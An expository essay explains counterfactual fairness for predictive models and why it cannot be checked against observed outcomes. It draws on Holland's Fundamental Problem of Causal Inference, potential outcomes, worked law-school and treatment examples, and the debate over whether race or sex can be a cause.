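# The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and Why Counterfactual Fairness Cannot Be Checked Against Observed Outcomes

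## What counterfactual fairness asks of a predictor

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for models that make predictions about people, such as those used by lenders, insurers and universities. A model meets the standard if each person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex, even after accounting for everything else about them that this would have changed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) as a way to stop models from passing on the effects of past discrimination. But each person has only one actual group and one actual history, so nobody observes the alternative. The statistician Paul Holland named this limit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

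A law school might use a model to predict an applicant's average first-year grade from the applicant's group, A, which is either 0 or 1, and entrance test score, X. A is called the protected attribute, and X stands for the features, of which there is only one here. The prediction is written Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), and the outcome, Y, is the actual grade the school records at the end of the year. One applicant belongs to group 0 and scored 60 out of 100, and the model predicts a grade of 3.0. The question is whether that prediction depended on the applicant's group.

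We can't tell whether a model is counterfactually fair just by reading its formula. A formula that uses only the test score never mentions A, but the score may depend on A, for example because one group had worse schools or less money for tutoring. We would need to know what the same applicant would have scored as a member of group 1, and what the model would then have predicted. We can't get either number from the recorded grade, because the applicant earned it as a member of their actual group.

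Statisticians call such quantities potential outcomes. X₀ is the score the applicant would have with A = 0, and X₁ is the score with A = 1. Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁ are the corresponding predictions. All four belong to a single unit (one person at one time). The applicant is in group 0, so X₀ is the score on file, 60, and Ŷ₀ is the prediction on file, 3.0. X₁ and Ŷ₁ are unobserved.

### Calculating the missing score

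A structural causal model fills the gap by assumption. It consists of equations that each give one variable as a function of its causes, and background variables U that represent the relevant causes nobody recorded. U has a probability distribution, and no other variable in the model affects U. Given a value of U, the equations determine all the other variables.

For the law school, let the equation for the score be

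X = 10A + U.

Under this equation, membership of group 1 adds ten points to anybody's score, and U covers whatever else goes into it, such as knowledge, practice and luck on the day. Kusner and colleagues adopt a three-step calculation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this kind of model:

1. Infer U from the person's facts. The applicant has A = 0 and X = 60, so U = 60. Pearl's term for this step is abduction.
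2. Change A. Whatever produced the applicant's group in reality, replace it with A = 1, and leave U and the equation for X alone.
3. Recompute. The new score is X₁ = 10 + 60 = 70, and the model makes its prediction again from the new values.

If the school predicts grades with Ŷ = X/20, the applicant gets 3.0 in reality and 3.5 in the hypothetical case, so the prediction depends on the group and is not counterfactually fair. The formula Ŷ = (X − 10A)/20 is counterfactually fair, even though it uses the protected attribute. It gives the applicant 60/20 = 3.0 in reality and (70 − 10)/20 = 3.0 in the hypothetical case. Every other applicant's prediction would also stay the same, because X − 10A equals U.

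Holding U fixed while A changes makes the hypothetical applicant the same person as the real one, but it relies on assumptions. Nothing in the applicant's file shows that group membership is worth ten points, or that it is worth the same amount to everyone. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, note that the three steps require full knowledge of the causal model, including the equations and the distribution of the background variables.

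### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for any features x and any group a that a person may have,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take. The notation is dense, and most of it corresponds to a step in the calculation above.

- **X = x, A = a**, to the right of the bar, are the person's actual facts. They are the same on both sides of the equation, even on the side where A changes, because their job is to supply evidence about U.
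- **Ŷ_{A←a}(U)** is the prediction with A set to the value it already has. That is just the ordinary prediction.
- **Ŷ_{A←a′}(U)** is the prediction after A has changed and X has changed with it. The shorter notation Ŷ_a′ means the same thing.
- **P** is there because the person's facts may not pin down U, in which case the hypothetical prediction has a range of possible values with a probability for each.

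The capital U has confused some readers. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that U denotes a random quantity, not the index of a particular person. Silva adds that the formula could equally well have omitted U and used potential outcomes. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) states the definition in a similar way, as an equality of two distributions given the person's actual features and group.

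Suppose instead that the school sees only whether an applicant passed the test, with a pass mark of 60, and admits everyone who passed. Let U be 45, 55, 65 or 75 with equal probability in both groups. An applicant from group 1 who passed must have a U of 55, 65 or 75, since 45 + 10 is below 60. Had this applicant belonged to group 0, they would have passed only with a U of 65 or 75. The probability of admission is therefore 1 on the left side of the definition and 2/3 on the right, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

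For a model that computes a fixed answer from A and X, the left side puts all of its probability on the prediction the person actually got. The right side can match it only if the hypothetical prediction equals the actual one with certainty. If the model adds random noise of its own, the two predictions may differ in a particular case as long as their distributions agree. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the two predictions to be equal with probability one. They preferred the looser version, partly because they found it unclear whether independent noise would count as unfair.

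The definition does not include the recorded outcome Y. As Silva points out, a school could satisfy it by flipping a coin for each applicant, though the predictions would be useless. An accurate predictor can also fail the definition. Kusner and colleagues give the case of a bank whose customers default more often in one group because prejudiced employers refuse to hire them. A model that correctly predicted every default would still fail, because some customers would not have defaulted had they belonged to the other group.

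### The same person with a different score

Under the 2017 definition, the prediction must stay the same when A changes and any features in X that A affects change with it. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes changing the attribute, calculating the new features, and then checking whether the model's output has changed. Some descriptions make it easy to misread the definition as if only the field for A were edited and the rest of the file stayed the same. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a measure that counts how many people's predicted labels would change if their demographic information changed with all other factors held fixed. If those factors include the features, this measure differs from counterfactual fairness as defined in 2017.

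In the law school example, the two readings lead to opposite conclusions. If we change A but keep X at 60, the unfair formula Ŷ = X/20 looks fair because its prediction doesn't change. The prediction from the fair formula, Ŷ = (X − 10A)/20, moves from 3.0 to 2.5, so that formula looks unfair.

Comparing two similar people goes wrong in the same way. Suppose a second applicant also scored 60 but belongs to group 1. Under the assumed equation, this applicant has U = 50, ten points below the first. The formula X/20 gives both applicants 3.0, but it is counterfactually unfair to each because their predictions would change if their group changed. The formula (X − 10A)/20 gives them 3.0 and 2.5 despite their equal scores, and neither prediction would change with a change of group. Silva explains that one person would not in general have the same X under both values of A, so a comparison at equal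 X compares two different kinds of people.

### Why leaving out the attribute can create unfairness

Kusner and colleagues argue that withholding race or sex from a model, an approach called fairness through unawareness, is not enough to make it fair. In their example, a car insurer wants to predict accident rates, Y. Aggressive driving, U, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also makes drivers more likely to prefer red cars, X. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it will charge that group more for reasons unrelated to how its members drive.

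Suppose the liking for red is a number, X = A + U, and the accident rate is Y = U, where A and U are independent and have equal variance. The best linear prediction of Y from X alone is X/2 plus a constant. Changing a driver's group from 0 to 1 raises X by one and the predicted accident rate by a half, but doesn't change the driver's actual accident rate. If the insurer also uses A, the best linear prediction becomes X − A, which equals U, so changing the driver's group doesn't affect it. Kusner and colleagues prove this result for any linear model with this causal structure and non-zero coefficients.

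A red car is weaker evidence of aggression for a driver whose group tends to like red cars anyway. An insurer that knows A can give the car less weight for those drivers, but without A it has to treat every red car the same.

Adding the attribute does not always make a predictor counterfactually fair, however. Kusner and colleagues also describe a university that predicts graduates' success, where discrimination affects both that success and the grades used as features. An ordinary regression on X and A will then learn the direct effect of A on Y and include it in the predictions. A similar problem arises when a city predicts arrests from neighbourhood and race, if segregation shaped where people live and the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The insurer, the university and the city could all run the same regression on the same kinds of input, but only the insurer's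 would be counterfactually fair, because the causal relationships between the variables differ.

A descendant of A is a variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. A predictor that uses no descendants of A is counterfactually fair whatever the equations look like, because changing A changes none of its inputs. U is not a descendant of A, so the predictors above that reduce to U are counterfactually fair. Recorded features are often descendants of A, and Kusner and colleagues expect that in many problems few, if any, will be free of the influence of race or sex.

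This makes the standard strict, and some researchers think it is too strict. Karvanen and colleagues give the example of hiring, where gender may affect education but an employer who considers education is arguably doing nothing wrong. "Path-specific" versions of the definition therefore let A influence the prediction along routes that someone has judged acceptable and block the others. People can disagree about which routes are acceptable, as graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 show. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, largely because more women applied to the most selective departments (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*). Whether the gap was fair depends on whether one regards the choice of department as free or as a product of upbringing. Kusner and colleagues accept path-specific versions as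 a legitimate extension, but these still compare one person's actual and hypothetical predictions, so the problem of the missing outcome remains.

### Why an average is not enough

It would be simpler to ask only that group membership make no difference on average. In Pearl's notation, do(A = 1) means setting A to 1 for everybody, whatever their actual group, and the simpler criterion for a yes-or-no prediction is

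P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)).

Kusner and colleagues reject this as a definition of fairness because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Half of the people could suffer strong discrimination and the other half enjoy strong favour, and the equation would still hold. Loftus and colleagues construct an extreme case. Let U be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let 1 mean admission:

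| Background U | Prediction if A = 0 | Prediction if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The school would admit half of the applicants if everybody were in group 0, and the other half if everybody were in group 1. The average effect of the group is therefore zero, even though changing any applicant's group would change the decision for that applicant. Comparing only applicants with the same test score does not fix the criterion if A affects the score, because applicants with the same score can then differ in U, as the two who scored 60 did.

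Kusner and colleagues argue that defending the average criterion by saying individual effects are unlikely to cancel so neatly in practice is "just a counterfactual claim in disguise". They seem right, since denying that individual effects cancel is itself a claim about individual effects. But as Loftus and colleagues acknowledge, the average criterion has the advantage of not requiring assumptions about how a person's two outcomes are related, when nobody can ever observe both. They still choose the individual standard because, they argue, people commonly understand fairness as concerning individuals.

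The two criteria use different kinds of probability distribution. An observational distribution describes what happens without intervention, such as the predictions for applicants who are in fact in group 1. Demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, is a condition on observational distributions. An interventional distribution describes what would happen if someone set a variable for everybody, and the average criterion uses this kind. A counterfactual distribution relates a unit's actual values to the values it would have had under another cause. Counterfactual fairness needs this kind because it concerns the predictions that applicants with A = 0 and X = 60 would have received in group 1.

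The three can lead to quite different conclusions. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) calculate all of them for an invented drug that doctors give mainly to the patients it helps. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not, so the drug looks beneficial. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would if nobody did. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate the 2% figure because they wrote the equations themselves. No experiment could produce it, because nobody can bring those patients back and give them the drug.

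## Why one person's two outcomes are never both observed

The law school's missing test score is one case of a problem that affects every claim about cause and effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains the problem with a simple model. The model has a population of units, each written u, which can be people, households, plots of land or pieces of laboratory equipment. Either of two causes can act on a unit, a treatment t or a control c. The model includes both because an effect is always relative to an alternative. "The drug helped" is incomplete until we know whether the patient would otherwise have taken another drug or nothing.

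After the cause has acted, a researcher measures a response, Y. In Holland's model Y can be any response, so for the law school it could be the test score or the prediction as well as the recorded grade. Holland writes a unit's two potential outcomes as Y_t(u) and Y_c(u). The effect of t on the unit is the difference between them:

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

The variable S records which cause acted on the unit. The researcher sees Y_t(u) if S = t and Y_c(u) if S = c. Holland writes the observed response as Y_S. The model has three variables, S, Y_t and Y_c, but a dataset contains only S and Y_S.

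The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference is that nobody can observe both Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) for the same unit u, so, in Holland's words, "it is impossible to observe the effect of t on u".

The economist Guido Imbens and the statistician Donald Rubin give a small medical example. In Imbens and Rubin (2010), *Causality*, a draft chapter of their textbook, four invented patients receive either surgery or a drug, and the outcome is how many years they live afterwards. The hospital's records would look like this:

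| Patient | Treatment received | Years with surgery | Years with the drug | Effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgery | 7 | ? | ? |
| 2 | Drug | ? | 6 | ? |
| 3 | Surgery | 5 | ? | ? |
| 4 | Drug | ? | 8 | ? |

Every row lacks one outcome, so every row also lacks the effect. With three possible treatments, each row would lack two of the three outcomes.

Statisticians wrote about unobserved outcomes for decades before Holland named the problem. In 1923, Jerzy Neyman published a Polish paper on crop trials, part of which later appeared in English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). He gave each plot of land a "potential yield" for every crop variety, although a plot could grow only one of them. He imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot with the yield written on it. When a plot's ball is drawn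 from one urn, the balls for that plot disappear from all the others.

For the next fifty years, researchers used this notation almost exclusively for randomised experiments. Rubin extended it to studies without randomisation. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), he advised researchers to randomise whenever they could, but considered carefully controlled data from other studies a reasonable and often necessary substitute. Holland's model is a simplified version of Rubin's.

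### The fourth grader and the light switch

Holland emphasizes the word "observe". Nobody can see both of a person's outcomes, but we can still have well-founded beliefs about the unseen one. Two of Holland's examples show how much the strength of those beliefs can vary.

In one example, the unit is a particular fourth grader, t is a new year-long arithmetic programme, c is the standard programme, and Y is a test score at the end of the year. The child can spend that year in only one of the programmes. Taking the other programme afterwards wouldn't show what the child would have scored in it that year, because the child would be a year older and already have learned a year's arithmetic.

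In the other example, the unit is a room, t is flicking the light switch, c is leaving it alone, and Y is whether the light is on a moment later. If somebody flicks the switch in a dark room and the light comes on, we observe only the outcome under t. Most people would say they also know the outcome under c, because they assume the light would otherwise have stayed off. Holland points out that we would be less sure of this if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. We observe one outcome in each example, and the only difference is that with the light switch we can easily believe the assumption that supplies the other.

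People cannot run the light-switch test on themselves by taking an aspirin for one headache and nothing for the next. Imbens and Rubin call it a "fundamental mistake" to treat the same person at two different times as one unit. The second headache may be milder, or the person may have become less sensitive to aspirin. Comparing the two headaches can be informative only if we assume that such differences don't matter.

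### Assuming that moments or units are alike

Holland describes two general ways around the problem. One, the "scientific solution," is to assume that two moments, or two units, are alike in the ways that matter.

A laboratory scientist may apply c to a piece of equipment, measure the response, then apply t and measure again. Treating the difference between the two responses as the effect requires two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response to c doesn't depend on when the scientist applies it. Causal transience means that applying c and measuring the response doesn't change how the equipment later responds to t. A light switch normally satisfies both. Causal transience doesn't hold for the fourth grader, because a year in the standard programme changes what the child can gain from the new one.

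The scientist may instead take two units and apply t to one and c to the other. This requires unit homogeneity, the assumption that both units would respond identically to t and identically to c. Laboratory scientists make this plausible by preparing specimens until they look the same in every relevant respect. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives a human equivalent, identical twins of whom only one receives the treatment. Comparing the twins would reveal an individual effect if we believed that only the treatment made their outcomes differ.

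Holland calls these assumptions untestable. To check that the treated twin would have responded to the control just as the other twin did, we would need the treated twin's outcome under the control, which is the missing value. Careful work can make the assumption convincing, and Holland notes that science has progressed very far this way, but the scientist can never be certain of it.

### Averaging over a population

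Holland's "statistical solution" gives up on the individual effect and estimates the average effect, T, over a whole population. Writing E for an average over all units,

T = E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c).

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c). Estimating the difference of the averages doesn't require two outcomes from the same unit, because some units can provide information about E(Y_t) and others about E(Y_c).

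The units that received t, however, provide only the average of Y_t among themselves, written E(Y_t | S = t). This may differ from the average for everybody. Imbens and Rubin made up their four patients, so they can fill in the question marks:

| Patient | Years with surgery | Years with the drug | Effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | +6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
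| Average | 6 | 4 | +2 |

Surgery adds two years of life on average compared with the drug. But the doctor in the example somehow knows which treatment is best for each patient and gives it. In the resulting records, shown in the earlier table, surgery patients live 6 years on average and drug patients live 7. Surgery looks a year worse because the doctor gave the drug to the patients who do well on it.

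Random assignment prevents this. If a coin decides who has surgery, the decision has nothing to do with how any patient would respond, so S is statistically independent of Y_t and Y_c. The patients who receive each treatment are then typical of the whole population, apart from chance differences:

E(Y_t | S = t) = E(Y_t) and E(Y_c | S = c) = E(Y_c).

Substituting these into the formula for T gives

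T = E(Y_S | S = t) − E(Y_S | S = c),

which contains only observed quantities. The average effect is the difference between two observed means.

There are six ways to choose two of the four patients for surgery. The difference in means is −1 for the doctor's choice, and 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5 for the others. A single random assignment of so few patients could therefore be badly misleading, but the six differences average exactly 2, the true effect. Neyman proved in 1923 that this holds in general. With many patients, chance differences between the groups shrink, and one experiment can estimate T accurately.

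### Opposite effects that average to zero

Even a perfect estimate of T may say little about a particular unit, because opposite effects can cancel, as they did in the admissions example earlier. Suppose the new arithmetic programme affects four pupils as follows:

| Pupil | Score in the new programme | Score in the standard programme | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | −20 |
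| Cara | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| Dan | 70 | 90 | −20 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 0 |

Comparing the full set of scores instead of the averages wouldn't reveal the 20-point effects, because both columns contain the same scores: 60, 70, 80 and 90. A huge randomised trial on pupils like these would find the same spread of scores in both programmes, just as it would if the choice of programme made no difference to anybody.

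Neyman and Ronald Fisher, who founded the modern theory of experimental design, argued about this distinction in 1935. Holland explains that when Neyman said a treatment had no effect, he meant that the average effect was zero, while Fisher meant that the effect was zero for every unit. Neyman thought that if the average yields were equal, it was "uninteresting and academic" whether the treatments affected individual plots. That is reasonable for a farmer who cares about the total harvest, but Ben's parents would care about the effect on Ben.

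For a predictor that adds no random noise, counterfactual fairness is a hypothesis of Fisher's kind. A randomised experiment can refute such a hypothesis, since a difference in means too large to be chance shows that the treatment affected somebody. But equal means don't confirm it, as the example of the four pupils shows.

If we assumed a constant effect, meaning that Y_t(u) − Y_c(u) equals T for every unit, we could get from the average back to the individual and fill in each missing outcome by adding or subtracting T. The law school's equation, X = 10A + U, includes this assumption. It is common in statistics, where it is also called additivity. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of an online textbook, describes classic linear methods as relying on it, mostly implicitly.

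To partly check whether the effect is constant, Holland suggests dividing the population into subgroups, estimating the average effect in each, and comparing the results. If the averages differ, the effect can't be constant, but matching averages don't prove that it is.

The check is partial because effects can also cancel within a subgroup. Suppose Ann and Ben go to one school, and Cara and Dan go to another. A trial that compared the two schools would find an average effect of zero in each, so the constant-effect assumption would pass the check, although it is wrong by 20 points for every pupil. Comparing Ann and Cara with Ben and Dan would expose the error, but the researchers never see the column of effects, so they have to guess how to group the pupils.

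### When the cause is race or sex

Holland did not think that race or sex could be a cause, because a person can't change such an attribute and remain the same unit. Even if each law school applicant does have both scores, X₀ and X₁, we still don't observe X₁ for the applicant from group 0 who scored 60. Holland's solutions are also much harder to apply here than in a laboratory or a drug trial.

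To be measured in both groups, a person would have to grow up in group 0, take the test, then grow up again in group 1 and take the test again. Even if this were possible, the schools would have changed by the second childhood, which violates temporal stability. The first childhood would also have changed the person, which violates causal transience.

Comparing two people requires someone from group 1 who would have had the same score as our applicant if both were in group 1, and also if both were in the other group. Identical twins rarely help because they almost always share both race and sex. A brother and sister have the same parents, but they differ in their genes, friends and many life experiences. The school also can't just pick two applicants with similar files, as the example of the two who both scored 60 showed.

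The statistical solution needs ignorability of A, which means that group membership is independent of the potential outcomes, as it would be if it were assigned at random. Race is not randomly assigned, and it comes with parents, a neighbourhood and often a certain level of wealth. Sex is a better candidate, since chance largely determines it at conception. But models usually make predictions about people who have applied for something, such as a loan or a university place, and these applicants are not a random sample of everyone conceived.

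Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the causal models researchers commonly use for fairness imply a strong assumption that normally appears only in randomised trials. They consider this assumption unlikely to hold in general, and show that in many cases it can be rejected outright because the people in the sample were selected from a wider population.

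The law school example illustrates how selection does this. Suppose the school's equation is correct and the two groups are otherwise identical at birth. People apply only if they expect to do well on the test. The extra ten points lead some members of group 1 to apply who would not have applied as members of group 0, so the applicants from group 1 have lower background values, U, on average. If the difference in average U is five points, the observed gap in average scores is 10 − 5 = 5 points, half the true effect.

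Holland gives a general formula for this error. When the effect is constant, the observed difference in means equals

T + {E(Y_c | S = t) − E(Y_c | S = c)}.

The term in braces is the difference between the two groups' outcomes if both had received the control. For the school, it is the difference between the scores that the two sets of applicants would have had in group 0, which is −5. The school can't calculate it because the applicants from group 1 have no recorded scores as members of group 0.

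Even if someone could assign group membership at random, the experiment would estimate only an average effect, while the applicant wants to know what their own prediction would have been in another group. If the average effect were ten points, the effect on our applicant could still be zero or thirty.

### More people, more time or a better model

Adding patients to a study of two treatments doesn't solve the problem, because each new patient adds another missing outcome. A study of four million patients lacks four million outcomes. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) makes the same point about completely randomised experiments, in which each subject still has one missing outcome, so the individual effect can't be observed.

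A bigger sample improves our estimates of how outcomes are distributed under t and under c. It provides no information about how the two outcomes are paired within people, such as whether the pupils who score 80 in the new programme would have scored 60 or 100 in the standard one. This pairing is part of the joint distribution of the two potential outcomes. Every observation contains only one outcome from a pair, so nobody can ever draw a sample from the joint distribution, as *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) explains. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) applies this to fairness, where the pair is a person's responses under two values of the protected attribute.

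Neyman ran into this difficulty in 1923 while working out the margin of error for a comparison of two crop varieties. The formula includes r, the correlation between the yields of the two varieties on the same plot. Because no plot grows both, adding more plots would not have helped to estimate r. Neyman advised setting r to 1, accepting that this could make the margin of error too large. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar result for outcomes that are whole curves rather than single numbers. Even under the usual causal assumptions, no formula applied to the distribution of the observed data can always recover the individual effect as the paper defines it.

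With further assumptions, the joint distribution can sometimes be identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions together determine it uniquely. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) does this with two assumptions about a characteristic recorded before treatment. A hospital could use the method to estimate that a treatment harms, say, 5% of patients, but not to identify every patient in that 5%.

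Waiting doesn't help either. A forecaster can check tomorrow's forecast tomorrow, but the school will never observe an applicant's score in the other group. It could follow our applicant for thirty years and record every grade, job and salary, and all of them would be outcomes for a member of group 0. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who receives the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new surgery she would have died after one year, but her doctors couldn't learn that even by observing her for the rest of her life.

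Predictive accuracy measures how closely a model's predictions match recorded outcomes, so improving it doesn't guarantee better estimates of the unobserved ones. A model could reproduce every past applicant's test score in their actual group and still be wrong about the score each would have received in the other group.

Adding more features to the model lets researchers estimate average effects for narrower groups of people. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the average effect among people with the same recorded features, which can reveal strong effects that the overall average conceals. This is still an average, so if Ann and Ben have identical files but true effects of +20 and −20, the estimate for both is zero. A new feature might tell them apart, but researchers could not check whether further differences remained, because they never observe an individual effect to compare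 with the estimate.

To predict a person's missing outcome, researchers therefore have to assume some connection between it and the outcome they observed. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) identifies establishing this connection as the key challenge, in addition to the familiar problem that treated and untreated people may differ to begin with. The law school's equation connects the two outcomes by keeping U the same in both groups.

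Some researchers now propose simulating the missing outcome with a "digital twin", a computer model of a particular person. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) starts from the observation that randomised trials solve the problem only for populations, and that no standard study design produces the counterfactual. A digital twin of our applicant could produce a number for X₁. The school could check the twin's score for group 0 against the 60 on file, but it would have no observed score to compare with the twin's score for group 1.

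The school can run its prediction formula on any score, but it doesn't know which score the applicant would have had as a member of group 1.

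## Whether race or sex can be a cause in the required sense

The Fundamental Problem concerns two numbers that both exist, though only one can be observed. Holland did not think race and sex fit this description. In his view, the score our law school applicant would have had as a member of group 1 is undefined as well as unobserved. If he is right, the definition of counterfactual fairness compares a real prediction with an undefined one.

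### An attribute is not a treatment

Holland limits causes to things that could, at least in principle, be treatments in an experiment. The experiment can be unethical or impractical, as long as each unit could have received either treatment.

Holland compares three explanations for a student's good exam result. "She did well because her teacher coached her" fits his model, because it implies that she would have done worse without the coaching. "Because she studied" is a harder case, since studying is voluntary and an experimenter who stopped her from studying would be testing the effect of something imposed on her. "Because she is a woman" doesn't fit. Holland reads it as a statement of association, that women did better on the exam than men. It doesn't imply anything about how she would have done as a man, because he thinks a change of sex would make her a different unit.

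Formally, he defines an attribute as a function A(u) that gives each unit a single value, a or b. The response Y_a(u) exists only for units with the value a, and Y_b(u) only for units with the value b. No unit has both values, so the difference Y_a(u) − Y_b(u) is undefined for every unit. In the earlier table of surgery and drug patients, each question mark stood for a real but unobserved number. For Holland, a similar table of law school applicants should not have a column for the score in the other group. He and Rubin summarized this restriction as "no causation without manipulation".

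The formal argument is weaker than it looks because the treatment variable S(u) also has only one value per unit, since no patient had both surgery and the drug. S(u) differs from A(u) only in that it could have taken another value, so the argument depends on whether a person's race or sex could have been different too.

Holland returned to the subject in *Causation and Race* (2003). According to *Is race a cause?* (Marcellesi, 2013), he wrote there that, as a White person, he found it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black. But Holland did give race a role in causal studies, that of showing how the effects of other causes differ between groups. Suppose the law school offers tutoring to randomly chosen applicants and finds that it adds eight points on average in group 0 and three in group 1. Both figures are effects of tutoring, which any applicant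 could have had, so nobody has to imagine changing an applicant's group.

### Causes that no experimenter could apply

Marcellesi thinks Holland's standard excludes too much. Holland doubts that a pupil's achievement at primary school can cause the pupil's choice of secondary school, because he finds it hard to see achievement as a treatment. Marcellesi replies that achievement is obviously a cause, since it affects which schools will admit the pupil, and concludes that some causes have no well-defined individual effect. This may allow race to count as a cause, but it doesn't solve the problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires a well-defined hypothetical prediction.

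In his other reply, which is more useful here, Marcellesi imagines researchers who randomly assign genes to embryos thirty days after conception and swap the embryos between mothers, so that chance determines both the biological and the social influences on each child's race. The experiment would be unethical and is probably impossible today, but Holland's rule allows such experiments. It would fail to assign race only on the view that race depends on who a child's biological parents are. Marcellesi also argues that experiments are irrelevant, because a person might have been of another race even if no experimenter could have brought this about.

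Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended a similar position in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, list them among the writers who think that something can in principle be a cause even if we cannot manipulate it. Pearl agrees. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he writes that the demand for manipulation has become a "dogma" in some communities.

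Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, call the dispute "something of a storm in a teacup" for their own field. They would find it strange to deny that race or sex can cause disease. But they think an estimate of the size of the effect is meaningful only if readers roughly agree on what it would mean for people to have been of another race. For example, readers would need to agree on whether those people would have been of that race from conception and whether their genes would have been different.

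Whether a prediction is counterfactually fair usually depends on how much a change of group would change a person's score. For example, the formula (X − 10A)/20 is fair only if changing A from 0 to 1 would raise the score X by exactly ten points. An exception is a school that predicts a grade of 3.0 for everybody, which is fair no matter what a change of group involves.

### A change of race as shorthand for narrower changes

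Kusner and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race at a particular time as shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For our applicant, these might include a better school, more money for tutoring and teachers with higher expectations. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) similarly breaks race down into components, such as skin colour.

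This gives X₁ several meanings. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that the difficulty is often too many possible interventions rather than too few. One could change a person's appearance, how others see them, or even whether they live in a society with racial disparities, and each change would have different effects.

Suppose the law school considers three versions of the change from group 0 to group 1, and somehow knows what each would do to our applicant's score:

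| What changes | Score | Prediction from X/20 | Prediction from (X − 10A)/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual case) | 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Only the group stated on the form | 60 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| The group and the applicant's schooling from age 14 | 64 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| The group and everything it affects from birth | 70 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The formula X/20 gives the same prediction as in reality only if the change is limited to the form, while (X − 10A)/20 does so only if the change starts at birth. If the change starts at age 14, both formulas are unfair to the applicant.

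The 2017 definition rules out changing only the form, but it doesn't specify when the change begins. Weinberger considers a job candidate whom an employer rejected last week. If she had been of another race all her life, she might never have applied, so he doubts that she has this comparison in mind. Our applicant might likewise never have gone to law school, and then X₁ would not exist. A change made last week avoids this problem but leaves the test score unchanged, including any effect that disadvantage had on it.

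### Perceived race and lived race

In 2011, Rubin and the legal scholar James Greiner proposed studying perceived race, meaning what a decision maker believes a person's race is. This avoids Holland's objection because researchers can change a perception, for example by changing the name on a job application.

Perceived race can't simply replace race, however. Weinberger notes that an employer's perception of a candidate did not affect her current qualifications, because she acquired them earlier. Other people's perceptions, such as her teachers', may have affected them, but then one has to decide whose perceptions to change and when. Marcellesi raises the same difficulty for wage gaps that involve many employers, only some of whom may be prejudiced.

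Lived race, by contrast, includes everything that belonging to the group has caused in the person's life. The law school's model doesn't perceive applicants, so the closest equivalent to changing perceived race is changing the group listed on the form. That change would leave out any effect of worse schools on the applicant's score.

### When a group partly consists of its supposed effects

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that it is wrong to model discrimination as the effect of race on otherwise identical people. Her objection goes beyond the impossibility of manipulating race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the argument by distinguishing causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, while hydrogen and oxygen are constituents of water.

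Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main illustration is religion. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but if the whole Church gave up Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it means now. These beliefs and practices are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it. They think that many supposed effects of sex are likewise part of what sex is as a social status. In the Berkeley case, a causal analyst might ask how the university would have treated women if they had applied to the same departments as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that in our society mathematics is a "male-y thing", and that in a world where it wasn't, sex would have a different meaning and perhaps different effects.

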